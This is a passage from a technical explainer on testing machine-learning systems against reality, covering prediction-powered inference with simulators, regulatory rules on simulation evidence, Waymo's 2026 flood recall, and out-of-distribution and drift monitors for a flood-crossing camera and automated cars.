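These results hold only if the paired scenes and the simulation-only scenes are random draws from the same distribution, and that distribution matches the conditions the claim is about. If the council pairs only scenes from dry afternoons, when it is easier to send somebody out, it will measure the simulator's error on dry afternoons and apply that correction to storms. The system and the simulator must also stay the same during the test. If engineers adjust the simulator until it agrees with the paired scenes, the differences between simulated and real results will look smaller in those scenes than in others.

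Luo and colleagues add that using the same pairs to choose β and to calculate the estimate introduces a very small bias, which separate data would remove.

The number of pairs matters as well. *PPI++* (2023) presents a version of the method that estimates the best weight from the data, and describes the result as never worse than using the real measurements alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this is true only when the real sample is large. With a small sample, the estimated weight can be badly wrong. For normally distributed scores and unlimited simulation, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds

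1 / √(n − 2)

which is about 0.07 for 200 pairs but 0.24 for 20. If the tester uses half of the pairs to estimate the weight and the other half to estimate the score, and then swaps the halves, the thresholds rise to about 0.10 and 0.35. Splitting the data is still the safer choice. Mani and colleagues found that without it, the usual calculations tend to produce intervals that are too narrow.

Twenty pairs are too few to justify thinking that the simulator is good enough, so the tester needs some other reason to think so before seeing the results.

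### Uses on robots and cars

Badithela and colleagues tested PPI with a robot arm that picks up an object and puts it on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They scored each trial from 0, if the arm failed to grasp the object, to 1, for complete success, with partial credit in between.

For a model trained to pick up a tomato and then tested on the other objects, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 further simulated ones, the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score shrank about 14%, from 0.187 to 0.16. The researchers estimate that this saved more than 25% of the hardware trials needed to reach the same precision with real trials alone. The variance formula predicts a reduction in width of about 28%. The actual reduction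 was smaller partly because the researchers gave the simulator full weight and used intervals that are valid for any number of trials, which tend to be wider.

The results for π₀, a general-purpose robot model, show how much ρ depends on the choice of scenes. When the objects could start in any of four positions, ρ was 0.59 and the method saved over 20% of the real trials. When the researchers left out the fourth position, ρ fell to about −0.05 and the method saved none. The fourth position was harder than the others in both simulation and reality, which evidently produced most of the correlation. Among the three easier positions, the simulator couldn't predict which trials would go badly. Similarly, if a simulator of flood scenes reproduces only the difference in difficulty between day and night, it may look informative on a mix of day and night scenes but not on night scenes alone.

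The guarantee also assumes that the real objects and the additional simulated ones are random draws from one distribution, which is only an approximation. The additional objects came from a different collection, because no large set of real objects with matching 3D models exists. Badithela and colleagues removed simulated objects with no real counterpart, such as plates, but this doesn't make the assumption true.

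*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same approach to fine robot manipulation. It builds the simulated scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a place from photographs as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. It selects the scenes for real trials uniformly at random.

For cars, Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip maker NVIDIA, pair each recorded real drive with a simulated one. A simulator replays the recorded situation with the current software in control. They tested the method on public driving data, driving simulator outputs and a four-legged robot, and report lower uncertainty in each.

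Luo and colleagues also try to raise the correlation by training a second model to predict the real score from the simulated score and features of the scene. Pairs used for this training can't be used again for the estimate. Suppose a developer has 200 pairs with a correlation of 0.3, which give the same precision as about 220 real trials, and uses half of them for training. If the correlation rises to 0.8, the remaining 100 pairs give the precision of about 275 real trials. If it rises only to 0.6, they give the precision of about 156, which is less than before. Their condition for a net gain compares only the correlation terms and omits this loss of pairs. A developer who can train the second model on other data avoids the loss.

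Researchers still disagree about how to calculate the confidence interval. Badithela and colleagues tested the kind of interval Luo and colleagues use, which relies on a variance estimated from the data. In their experiments, these intervals seemed to contain the true average less often as the number of simulated runs grew, so running more simulations could make a tester more confident in an interval that is more likely to be wrong.

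### Rare failures

PPI estimates an average, and it is much less useful for showing that something almost never happens. Suppose the flood model fails in one real scene in 1,000 and the council has 200 paired scenes. The model has an 82% chance of passing all 200 real scenes. If it does, the real scores don't vary, so the council can't estimate their correlation with the simulated ones. A standard variance calculation would give a zero-width interval around an error rate of zero. By the 3/n rule, however, the rate could be as high as 1.5%.

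If the simulator reports 40 failures in 20,000 scenes, the pairs can't show whether those failures are real, because no paired scene contains one. The council could recreate the 40 scenes in reality, where this is safe. That would show whether the defects exist, but not how common they are. Badithela and colleagues suggest focusing real trials on scenes where simulation and reality differ most, but leave the method for future work. Luo and colleagues say that validation also requires developers to measure extreme cases and test known ways of failing, as well as estimate an average.

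Estimating the rate of road deaths still takes hundreds of millions of miles of real driving, even with simulation. Simulation can cheaply improve estimates of more common outcomes, such as how often a car brakes late.

### What regulators ask of simulation

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets a manufacturer use simulation as evidence but requires a credibility assessment of the whole set of simulation tools. The manufacturer has to describe what the tools can do, what they assume and where they stop being valid. It has to keep records of the data and software versions, and show that the people who run the tools are competent. It also has to verify that the software solves its equations correctly, validate the results against real measurements, and estimate the remaining uncertainty.

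The regulation lets the manufacturer propose how to measure a simulator's agreement with the real world and what thresholds to meet, and the approval authority judges whether these suit the intended use. This is more sensible than setting one threshold for every simulator, since a simulator that is good enough for lane-keeping may be useless for floods. But a manufacturer could meet the documentation requirements without calculating how many real trials its simulation is worth. Figures such as "200 paired trials, ρ = 0.3" would be easier for the authority to judge.

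On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved global rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. They must also use credible testing methods, including simulation and track tests, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

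The rules were not yet in force in early December 2026, though many headlines had called them "adopted" in June. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, to the member governments on 30 July, and it becomes binding unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It will then apply only to countries that have joined the underlying 1958 agreement, which the United States has not joined.

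The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar question when a company uses simulation as evidence for a medical device. Its 2023 guidance on the credibility of computational models ties the amount of evidence needed to the risk of relying on the model. That risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. If a simulation of a heart valve only helps engineers choose which designs to test in the laboratory, modest validation may be enough. If the simulation replaces a laboratory test and a mistake could kill a patient, the company needs much stronger evidence.

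Applied to the ford, the FDA's approach would require little evidence for a simulator that suggests which pictures to collect, and much more for one that the council uses instead of collecting them. But the guidance covers models based on physics or other first principles, and excludes purely data-based models, including machine learning. A generative simulator has no equations for water that an engineer could check the code against, so almost all the evidence for its accuracy has to come from comparison with real measurements.

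### Waymo and the flooded road

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a generative simulator that produces artificial camera and lidar data for testing its cars. Waymo's examples included flooded streets, which are rare and dangerous to seek out with real cars.

On 20 April, a Waymo car entered a flooded road in San Antonio with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Waymo's recall filing, published by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The filing states that any vehicle in the recall may likewise slow but not stop on higher-speed roads after detecting a lane that may be impassable.

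Failure to detect water therefore doesn't explain what happened. The filing doesn't explain how well the car judged the depth or why the software kept it moving. It also doesn't describe how Waymo had trained or tested the software, so the February announcement is no reason to think that simulation caused the failure. The announcement also doesn't show that Waymo had tested this situation in the simulator. A simulator that can generate a flooded street provides evidence only after someone has run the relevant test and compared the results with reality.

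The relevant test would have to include the car's decision, because the San Antonio scene would have counted as a pass if testers had checked only whether the perception software detected the water.

Waymo's total mileage doesn't help much either, because nearly all of it was on dry roads. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets an impassable flooded lane once every million miles. In 170 million miles it would meet 170, and even if it stopped every time, the 3/n rule would only put an upper bound of about 1.8% on its failure rate. To get that bound below 1%, Waymo would need about 300 independent encounters without a failure. A closed track with controlled water could provide some of them, and paired simulation could add more if the correlation on flooded roads turned out to be high.

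On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, so that they would be less likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. This interim remedy changed the deployment distribution instead of the model, which is often the quickest way to make a safety claim more defensible, but it relies on predicting where the water will be. Despite the restrictions, a Waymo car was stranded in Atlanta after a heavy downpour in May, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

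In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dated 11 May, NHTSA said the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to describe it in an amended filing. By September, Waymo had updated its software to improve how the cars detect floodwater and adjust their routes, and had made its weather alerts react faster, CultureMap San Antonio reports. It resumed rides in San Antonio that month and opened them to all customers on 14 October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that by October the company said it had fixed the problems. These reports don't give the number of flooded roads on which Waymo tested the new software, so an outsider can't calculate a bound on how often it still fails.

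Texas had meanwhile tightened its rules. Companies now have to register with the state, prepare emergency plans with the local police and take part in a public engagement portal, according to Texas Public Radio. They can meet all of these requirements without showing whether their cars stop at a flood.

When heavy rain reached San Francisco in November, Waymo cars made a different kind of mistake. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that several blocked intersections, apparently because they would not drive through water, and one stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk. The reports don't establish whether the software updates contributed. But a test that counted only how often a car enters deep water would not have counted these failures. Waymo also needs to measure how often its cars stop for water they could safely cross, and where they stop, which takes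 separate real trials.

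## Can a deployed system notice that its inputs have changed?

An error rate from a test applies to a deployed system only while the system's inputs resemble those in the test. To detect changes, software can check each input on its own and flag, for example, a picture of the ford under snow. It can also check a stream of inputs together, which may reveal a change even when each picture looks familiar. For example, the share of pictures showing murky water might rise from one in ten to four in ten.

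In their survey for safety engineers, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call for monitoring over both short and long periods. For example, the lights in a warehouse can fail suddenly, while the plants around a farm robot change slowly as they grow.

### Scoring a single picture

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike inputs from the distribution the training data came from. An OOD detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

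The simplest score uses the model's confidence. A classifier computes a number z_k, called a logit, for each possible answer k. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The detector flags the picture if the largest probability is low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this simple method often still matches the best newer ones.

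Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. If the ford's model computes 10 for "passable" and 5 for "impassable", the probability of "passable" is 99.3%. Logits of 2 and −3 give the same 99.3%, although the model responded much more weakly to the second picture. The energy score keeps this information:

E = −log Σₖ exp(z_k)

The first picture has an energy of about −10 and the second about −2. The detector treats higher energy as more unusual, so it would flag the second picture first.

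A third method measures distance in feature space. A picture's features h are the numbers that the network computes just before the logits. From the training pictures, developers calculate the average features μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around these averages. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

D² = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

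Dividing by the covariance matters because some features vary much more than others. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A picture 20 units from the average on the first feature has a distance of 2, whereas one only 5 units away on the second has a distance of 5. *Mahalanobis++*, by Müller and Hein, reports that such distances are among the most effective scores on large image collections, but that their performance varies a lot between models. Rescaling every feature vector to the same length helps.

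Developers can also train a generative model to estimate the probability density p(x) of ordinary pictures, and flag pictures with low density. But a low-density picture doesn't necessarily come from a different source. Suppose the brightness of ordinary pictures follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the brightness of pictures from a failing camera follows the same curve centered on 2. Readings of 2 and −2 have equal density under the first curve, so the detector treats them alike. But the failing camera is 7.4 times as likely as the working one to produce a reading near 2, and only about 1/400 as likely to produce one near −2.

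Li and colleagues make this point with the same pair of curves. In one of their experiments, a density model of image features got steadily better at detecting out-of-distribution images as they made the model less accurate.

### Rare inputs and false alarms

Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is OOD. A detector catches 95% of these and has a false-alarm rate (the share of normal frames that it wrongly flags) of 5%. In 10,000 frames, it catches 0.95 OOD frames on average and wrongly flags 0.05 × 9,999 ≈ 500 normal ones. The share of alarms that are genuine is

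0.95 / (0.95 + 499.95) ≈ 1/527

The ford's camera takes 288 pictures a day, so the council would get about 14 false alarms a day and a real one roughly every five weeks. A car checking ten frames a second would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour.

For half the alarms to be genuine, the detector would have to raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 10,500 normal frames while still catching 95% of the OOD frames. By the 3/n rule, the council would have to test it on more than 31,000 independent normal frames without a false alarm to show that the rate is that low.

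Waiting for three flagged frames in a row would cut the false-alarm rate to 1 in 8,000 (0.05³) only if the frames were independent. But if low sun on the water causes a false alarm at 5 pm, it will probably cause others at 5:05 and 5:10.

*A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Zou and Liu) presents a decision rule that controls the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false. This suits an operator who wants nine in ten alarms to be genuine. The rule doesn't improve the underlying score, so an operator with a weak score would have to accept more missed out-of-distribution frames.

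Most research papers report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution (OOD) input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't depend on how rare OOD inputs are, so when they are very rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still produce hundreds of false alarms for each OOD input it detects.

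### Thresholds after synthetic training

Synthetic training makes the threshold harder to set. If developers fit a detector on rendered pictures, the real camera's noise, lens and colours are all new to it, so an ordinary dry afternoon at the ford may be nearly as far from the training features as a snowstorm is.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the training distribution from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which developers intend the system to work. An input can be inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. For a model trained only on rendered images, this could be true of almost every image the camera records.

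A threshold that flags 5% of held-out rendered pictures might flag 90% of ordinary real ones. Developers should instead collect ordinary pictures from the actual camera, for example 1,000 of them, and set the threshold just below the 50th-highest score. About 5% of later ordinary pictures will then exceed it, provided that conditions stay similar. The 1,000 pictures need to cover different seasons and times of day. Somebody should also check them, because if many come from a week when mud covered the lens, the detector will treat a muddy lens as normal.

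Moving the threshold corrects the false-alarm rate, but the detector may then miss most changes in its inputs. If the difference between rendered and real pictures accounts for most of the distance, a real picture of snow may score barely higher than a real picture of dry gravel. Developers can reduce this problem by calculating the average features and the covariance from real pictures too. They don't need depth labels for this if they use one overall average instead of one per class.

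Some differences should not cause an alarm. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid obstacles in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under black ceilings, but systems based on neural networks often report high uncertainty there. Similarly, if the ford's model reads real pictures correctly, the fact that they don't look rendered should not cause an alarm.

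### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that better thresholds and scoring formulas can't fix the main problem, which is that neither a classifier's uncertainty nor feature distance measures the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose between the known answers, and feature distance measures how unusual the learned features are. Training a model only to separate shallow water from deep doesn't require it to learn what a fallen tree looks like. If a tree blocks the dry ford, the model may output "passable" with 99% confidence.

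In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to sort pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network's features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats, because training had not required it to tell them apart.

Confidence scores failed in two ways. Many ordinary pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, show several objects, which lowers a model's confidence in any one label. When the normal test pictures were all of this kind, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Models were also often confident about pictures of things absent from their training data. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of normal pictures also accepted more than 60% of OOD pictures on average.

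Li and colleagues then estimated how much of the failure came from the features. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both normal and OOD pictures, which gave it information that a real detector lacks. Even when the features came from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult test was more than 0.05 short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, though a more flexible classifier might separate the pictures better using the same features.

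Actual detectors did worse than this classifier, partly because many features didn't help distinguish normal pictures from OOD ones. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that helped detect one kind of OOD picture made other kinds harder to detect, so developers can't choose them without knowing which kinds the system will encounter.

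Several popular remedies had similar limits. One of them, outlier exposure, trains a model to be uncertain about a collection of unusual pictures. It improved detection of new classes on most tests, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of known classes, which a good model should still recognise.

Developers can also add an "other" class. In one experiment, a model learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other" but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. Combining several models, or estimating the uncertainty in a model's parameters, doesn't solve the problem either. More training data reduces uncertainty about the parameters without making strange inputs less common.

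This is a strong case against relying on an ordinary classifier to notice new kinds of objects. The scores still have some use, because many of them do better than chance. Also, in a model trained on cats, a broken camera may change the features far more than a dog does.

Benchmarks can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one benchmark's "OOD" set included a class the model had trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as complementary to the critique by Li and colleagues. It reports that they used clean benchmarks, so this error doesn't account for their results.

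### One layer among several

Engineers who work on safety monitoring accept much of this criticism. Hodge and colleagues describe out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as only one part of monitoring, and complain that some researchers treat "out-of-distribution" as if it meant "unsafe". A system may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one.

Dario and colleagues, who apply their framework to finding a runway during landing, likewise call OOD detection at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. They combine it with two other kinds of monitor. At the ford, the three could work as follows:

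- an ODD monitor checks that there is enough light and that the marker post is in view;
- an OOD monitor checks whether the picture resembles the training data;
- an out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the model is failing, such as an output that keeps switching between "passable" and "impassable".

They therefore judge monitors differently from Li and colleagues. If the ford's model works well in snow, a detector that ignores snow has missed a new distribution but not an error. For a council that wants to prevent accidents, catching errors is the more useful standard. It is also harder to test, because somebody has to find out when the model was wrong.

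An extra monitor helps only if it catches dangerous pictures that the others miss. Two monitors that each miss 40% of dangerous pictures will together miss 16% if their misses are independent, but 40% if they miss the same ones. Li and colleagues found that combining confidence with feature distance didn't consistently improve detection. This is unsurprising, because the network computes its confidence from the same features. A separate sensor, such as a rain gauge, would probably add more than a second score from the same network.

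False alarms add up as well. Two independent monitors with false-alarm rates of 5% would together flag 9.75% of ordinary pictures.

### Judging a stream

A system that monitors a stream of inputs can examine many new examples together, rather than judging one picture at a time. A two-sample test compares a set of recent inputs with a reference set of earlier ones. It calculates the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same distribution.

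The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as a picture's brightness or OOD score. Let F_ref(s) be the share of reference pictures that score s or less, and F_new(s) the same share of recent pictures. The test uses the largest gap between them:

D = maxₛ |F_ref(s) − F_new(s)|

With 200 independent pictures in each set, D, the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative score distributions, exceeds about 0.136 by chance only 5% of the time. If 10% of the reference pictures and 40% of the recent ones exceed a certain murkiness score, D is at least 0.30, which is a clear change.

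Pictures taken five minutes apart are not independent, so the council might use only one per day. It should also compare January with earlier Januaries, or the test will just detect the change of season. If it repeats the test every day with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year.

To compare many features at once, a monitor can use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This needs a function k that measures how similar two inputs are:

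MMD² = mean k(new, new′) + mean k(ref, ref′) − 2 · mean k(new, ref)

If nothing has changed, new pictures resemble old ones as much as they resemble each other, so the terms cancel. A result further above zero than chance would produce indicates a change.

Developers can also train a classifier to tell reference pictures from recent ones. They label the two sets 0 and 1, train on half of each and test on the rest. If the distribution has not changed, the classifier can only guess. On 400 independent test pictures, half old and half new, guessing gives 50% accuracy with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so 60% would be strong evidence of a change. This method is called "adversarial validation", the term used in the title of the credit-scoring paper from the first section.

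The classifier also estimates the probability that a particular picture belongs to the new data, which is close to what Li and colleagues want a detector to do. It can also help engineers find the cause of a change. For example, if wind has turned the camera, the classifier may rely on the edge of the picture. But it will use any difference between the two sets of pictures, including an irrelevant one such as a date stamp. It would also easily separate rendered pictures from real ones, so both sets should come from the deployed camera.

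Sequential change detection updates a running total with each new input instead of waiting for a complete set. A common version is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + s_t − ζ)

Here s_t is the latest score and ζ is a fixed allowance. The monitor raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. Suppose ordinary scores average 1.0, ζ is 1.2, and b is 3. W tends to fall by 0.2 per picture, so it stays near zero. If a change raises the average score to 1.5, W rises by about 0.3 per picture and passes b after about ten pictures, even if no single picture is unusual enough to trigger an alarm by itself.

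### Two monitors for automated cars

Two papers from 2026 apply change detection to trajectory prediction, in which an automated car forecasts the paths of nearby road users. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) monitors the forecast's error, which the car can measure once a nearby vehicle has moved.

Errors vary a lot even in ordinary traffic. Guo and Su found that errors switch between a low-error mode, typical of steady traffic, and a high-error mode, typical of dense traffic or sudden manoeuvres. They estimate that the chance of switching at each time step is 0.15 to 0.32 on highways and 0.5 to 0.9 in cities. A monitor that ignores this pattern may flag a difficult but normal stretch of road as a change in inputs.

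Their monitor therefore uses pairs of consecutive errors, which reflect both how large the errors are and how they follow one another. It collects errors in blocks of 50, calculates the MMD between each block's pairs and those from the training data, and adds the result to a CUSUM total.

Adapting an earlier proof, Guo and Su show that the upper bound on the average detection delay grows in proportion to the threshold b. The mean time to a false alarm is at least

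m · exp(q · b)

where m is the block length and q is a positive constant. A higher threshold therefore makes detection somewhat slower but false alarms much rarer.

The guarantees apply only if errors follow the two-mode model and ζ is smaller than the deviation the shift causes, and nobody knows that deviation in advance. In the experiments, Guo and Su set ζ to the average deviation on normal data. Subtracting exactly the average means the total has no tendency to fall on normal data, so a cautious user would choose a slightly higher value.

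The monitor did better than the older methods in the comparison on all three sets of driving recordings:

| Recordings | AUROC, new monitor | AUROC, best older method | FPR@95, new monitor | FPR@95, best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Mixed city traffic | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Dense city traffic | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

FPR@95 is presumably the false-alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of shifts. If so, even the highway result is too high for a car that reacts to every alarm. The new monitor also detected shifts 15 to 35% sooner at comparable false-alarm settings.

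Guo and Su used real recordings of normal traffic but simulated the shifts. To imitate the effects of hazards such as snow and sensor failures, they moved the recorded paths by about half a metre on average, and never by more than one metre. This raised the average forecast error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. A monitor of forecast errors should detect a jump that large, so the experiments don't show how well it would detect a real shift that raised errors only slightly.

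The design also depends on receiving the correct answer soon after making a prediction. A car can measure within seconds where another vehicle went, but the camera at the ford never receives the true water depth.

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, avoid the wait by using movements that the car has already observed. They split each observed path in half and train an extra network to predict the second half from the first. The original forecasting model stays unchanged. The score is not the prediction error L itself, but the size of its gradient:

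S = ‖∂L/∂h‖₂

where h is the input to the extra network's last layer. The gradient measures how sensitive the error is to small changes in h.

On the Shifts dataset, where the test recordings include cities and weather missing from the training data, this score reached an AUROC of 71.0%. The best older method reached 56.8%, and the error L alone reached 51.0%. On the Argoverse dataset, the researchers removed right turns, left turns or fast driving from the training data and later tried to detect them, with AUROCs of 71.3%, 70.3% and 79.2% respectively.

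On Argoverse, however, OOD scenes often had lower scores than normal ones, the opposite of what the method predicts. De Vita and colleagues suspect that removing so much data kept the training from converging. A monitor that flags only high scores would miss these low-scoring scenes. A developer would need examples of the shift to know whether it raises or lowers scores.

An AUROC of 71% is too low for reacting to a single scene, but it can be enough to detect a change across many scenes. If normal and shifted scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 71% means their averages differ by about 0.78 standard deviations. The average score of 50 independent scenes from a new city would then be about 5.5 standard errors from the old average, which would almost never happen by chance.

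De Vita and colleagues also tested whether their monitor could warn of crashes in a simple driving simulator. They trained the extra network only on safe drives. One second before impact, the score separated crashes from safe driving with an AUROC of 99.9% when merging, 96.1% at intersections and 95.8% at roundabouts. Computing the score took about 3 milliseconds. The test used 1,000 crashes and 1,000 safe drives, but crashes on real roads are so rare that even a small false-alarm rate would produce far more false warnings than genuine ones.

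### After an alarm

A monitor makes a system safer only if the system can respond to an alarm by doing something safer. Hodge and colleagues mention that it could ask a human operator to intervene or switch to a safe fallback with reduced performance. The ford's sign could change to "depth unknown, do not cross" while the council sends somebody to check. But with 14 false alarms a day, the sign would often close a passable road, and drivers might start to ignore it.

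Hodge and colleagues also warn that false alarms slow a system down and make operators distrust it, although they consider missed OOD inputs more serious in safety-critical work. They recommend that developers set numerical targets for both kinds of error before building the detector.

The right fallback depends on the situation. A car that stops when the road looks unfamiliar may block an intersection, as some Waymo cars did in San Francisco. It might do better to slow down, rely on another sensor or pull over where there is room. A remote operator can help only if there is time. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres in the one second of warning that De Vita and colleagues tested. Guo and Su intend their monitor to trigger a fallback, but leave the connection to the car's planning software for future work.

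When a stream of inputs has changed, engineers usually have more time to look for the cause. They may only need to clean the lens or turn the camera back. If the surroundings have changed, they should collect new real pictures, label them independently and measure the model's error rate on them. Retraining makes sense if that rate has risen, but not simply because the pictures look different.

Retraining changes the features, so developers also have to refit the detector and reset its threshold. Hodge and colleagues add that the safety case may need updating, including its description of the conditions in which the system can operate.

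If the software replaces its reference pictures with recent ones every month, it may never raise an alarm about a lens that gets slightly dirtier each month. The council should therefore keep some of the original pictures for comparison. It should also measure the water's depth from time to time, even when there is no alarm, because a flood can scour out the roadbed without changing how the pictures look.

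## What can no test of the inputs reveal?

A monitor that examines only pictures can't detect a change that doesn't affect the pictures. A short proof shows that this is true no matter how good the monitor is or how many pictures it gets.

### Two worlds with the same pictures

Suppose developers train the ford's model entirely in a simulator. One frame in ten shows a dark sheen where water lies in a hollow in the roadbed. The simulated hollow is shallow, so the model learns to output "passable" for these frames. It also classifies all the other frames correctly, so its accuracy in the simulator is 100%. At the real site, the sheen also appears in one frame in ten, but the hollow is deeper than the designers assumed, and the sheen always indicates deep water. For all other frames, the correct output is the same as in the simulator.

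Assume for now that the two worlds produce exactly the same pictures, equally often and in the same order. Then the proof takes three steps:

1. The monitor computes its result from the pictures alone, perhaps with some random numbers of its own.
2. Every sequence of pictures is equally likely in both worlds, and the monitor treats it the same way in both.
3. Added up over all sequences, the probability of an alarm is therefore the same in both worlds.

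At the real ford, the model's accuracy falls to 90% overall and to zero on the frames with the sheen, yet the monitor raises the alarm exactly as often as it would if the model were perfect. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the model is right has the same chance of an alarm when the model is wrong. The absence of an alarm gives no information either, so a council that initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the sheen means deep water should still think so after ten years without an alarm.

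The council could have the monitor flag every sheen as a precaution. That would protect drivers at this ford, but at a ford where the hollow is shallow, it would close the road in one frame out of ten.

A classifier could easily tell rendered pictures from real ones, since they never match exactly, but it would raise the same alarm at a real ford where the sheen is harmless. To catch the failure, a monitor has to distinguish between two real fords that differ only below the surface. Its alarm rates at the two fords can differ by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities of any set of picture sequences at the two fords. With a distance of 0.02, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch the failure at most 7% of the time. Small differences can add up over many pictures, but if there is no difference, more pictures don't help.

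### Estimating accuracy without labels

Researchers have developed many ways to estimate a deployed model's accuracy from unlabelled inputs, but all of them rely on an assumption about how the inputs relate to the correct labels.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC) in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The method assumes that the link between confidence and correctness stays the same. If a model gets 80 of 1,000 labelled pictures wrong, the developer sets a threshold so that 80 of those pictures have a confidence below it. If 150 of the next 1,000 unlabelled pictures fall below the threshold, the method estimates a 15% error rate. At the ford, the model made no mistakes in the simulator, so the threshold lies below every confidence value and the method estimates 100% accuracy at the real site too.

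Another approach trains a second model independently and counts how often the two disagree. *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, a 2026 paper on why separately trained models agree, cites earlier findings that this rate is an accurate estimate of the error on ordinary test data, and that agreement also follows a regular pattern under many shifts. With two possible answers, the models disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. If each has an error rate of e, and both are wrong together in a share b of cases, the disagreement rate is

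d = 2(e − b)

If two models each have an error rate of e and make the same mistake on a fraction b of inputs, the rate at which they disagree equals e only if b = e/2, meaning that each shares exactly half of its mistakes with the other. If both have an error rate of 10% and share all their mistakes, they never disagree. Two models trained in the same simulator would both classify the sheen as shallow water.

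The method can still be useful when its formal conditions fail. On a set of microscope images, *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.979 between agreement and accuracy, although the models' confidence was badly calibrated. That supports using agreement to rank cases by accuracy, but a correct ranking doesn't guarantee that any of the estimated accuracies is right.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises earlier estimators for taking all their evidence from the model under evaluation, and adds a large general-purpose model as a second source. Such a model may have learned from other places that a dark sheen often means deep water, but it still can't determine from the pictures whether it does at this ford.

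### Where the estimates work

ATC does well when the new pictures differ only mildly from the old ones. In *ALSA* (2025), ATC's estimates were off by an average of 1.27 percentage points on a newly collected version of a standard photo set and 2.28 points on artificially corrupted pictures.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that estimates a model's accuracy by adjusting its confidence separately for each class. The evaluation is one of the broadest recent ones, covering six tasks and 6,572 test settings, many of them artificially altered pictures. On three classification tasks, MOVAL's accuracy estimates were off by 3.09 points on average, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. Its estimates of the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, were off by 14.81 points. The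 researchers designed MOVAL mainly for changes in how a picture is taken, as when a hospital buys a different scanner but the disease looks much the same. They advise users to check for changes in the patient population or the meaning of the labels, which the pictures alone may not show.

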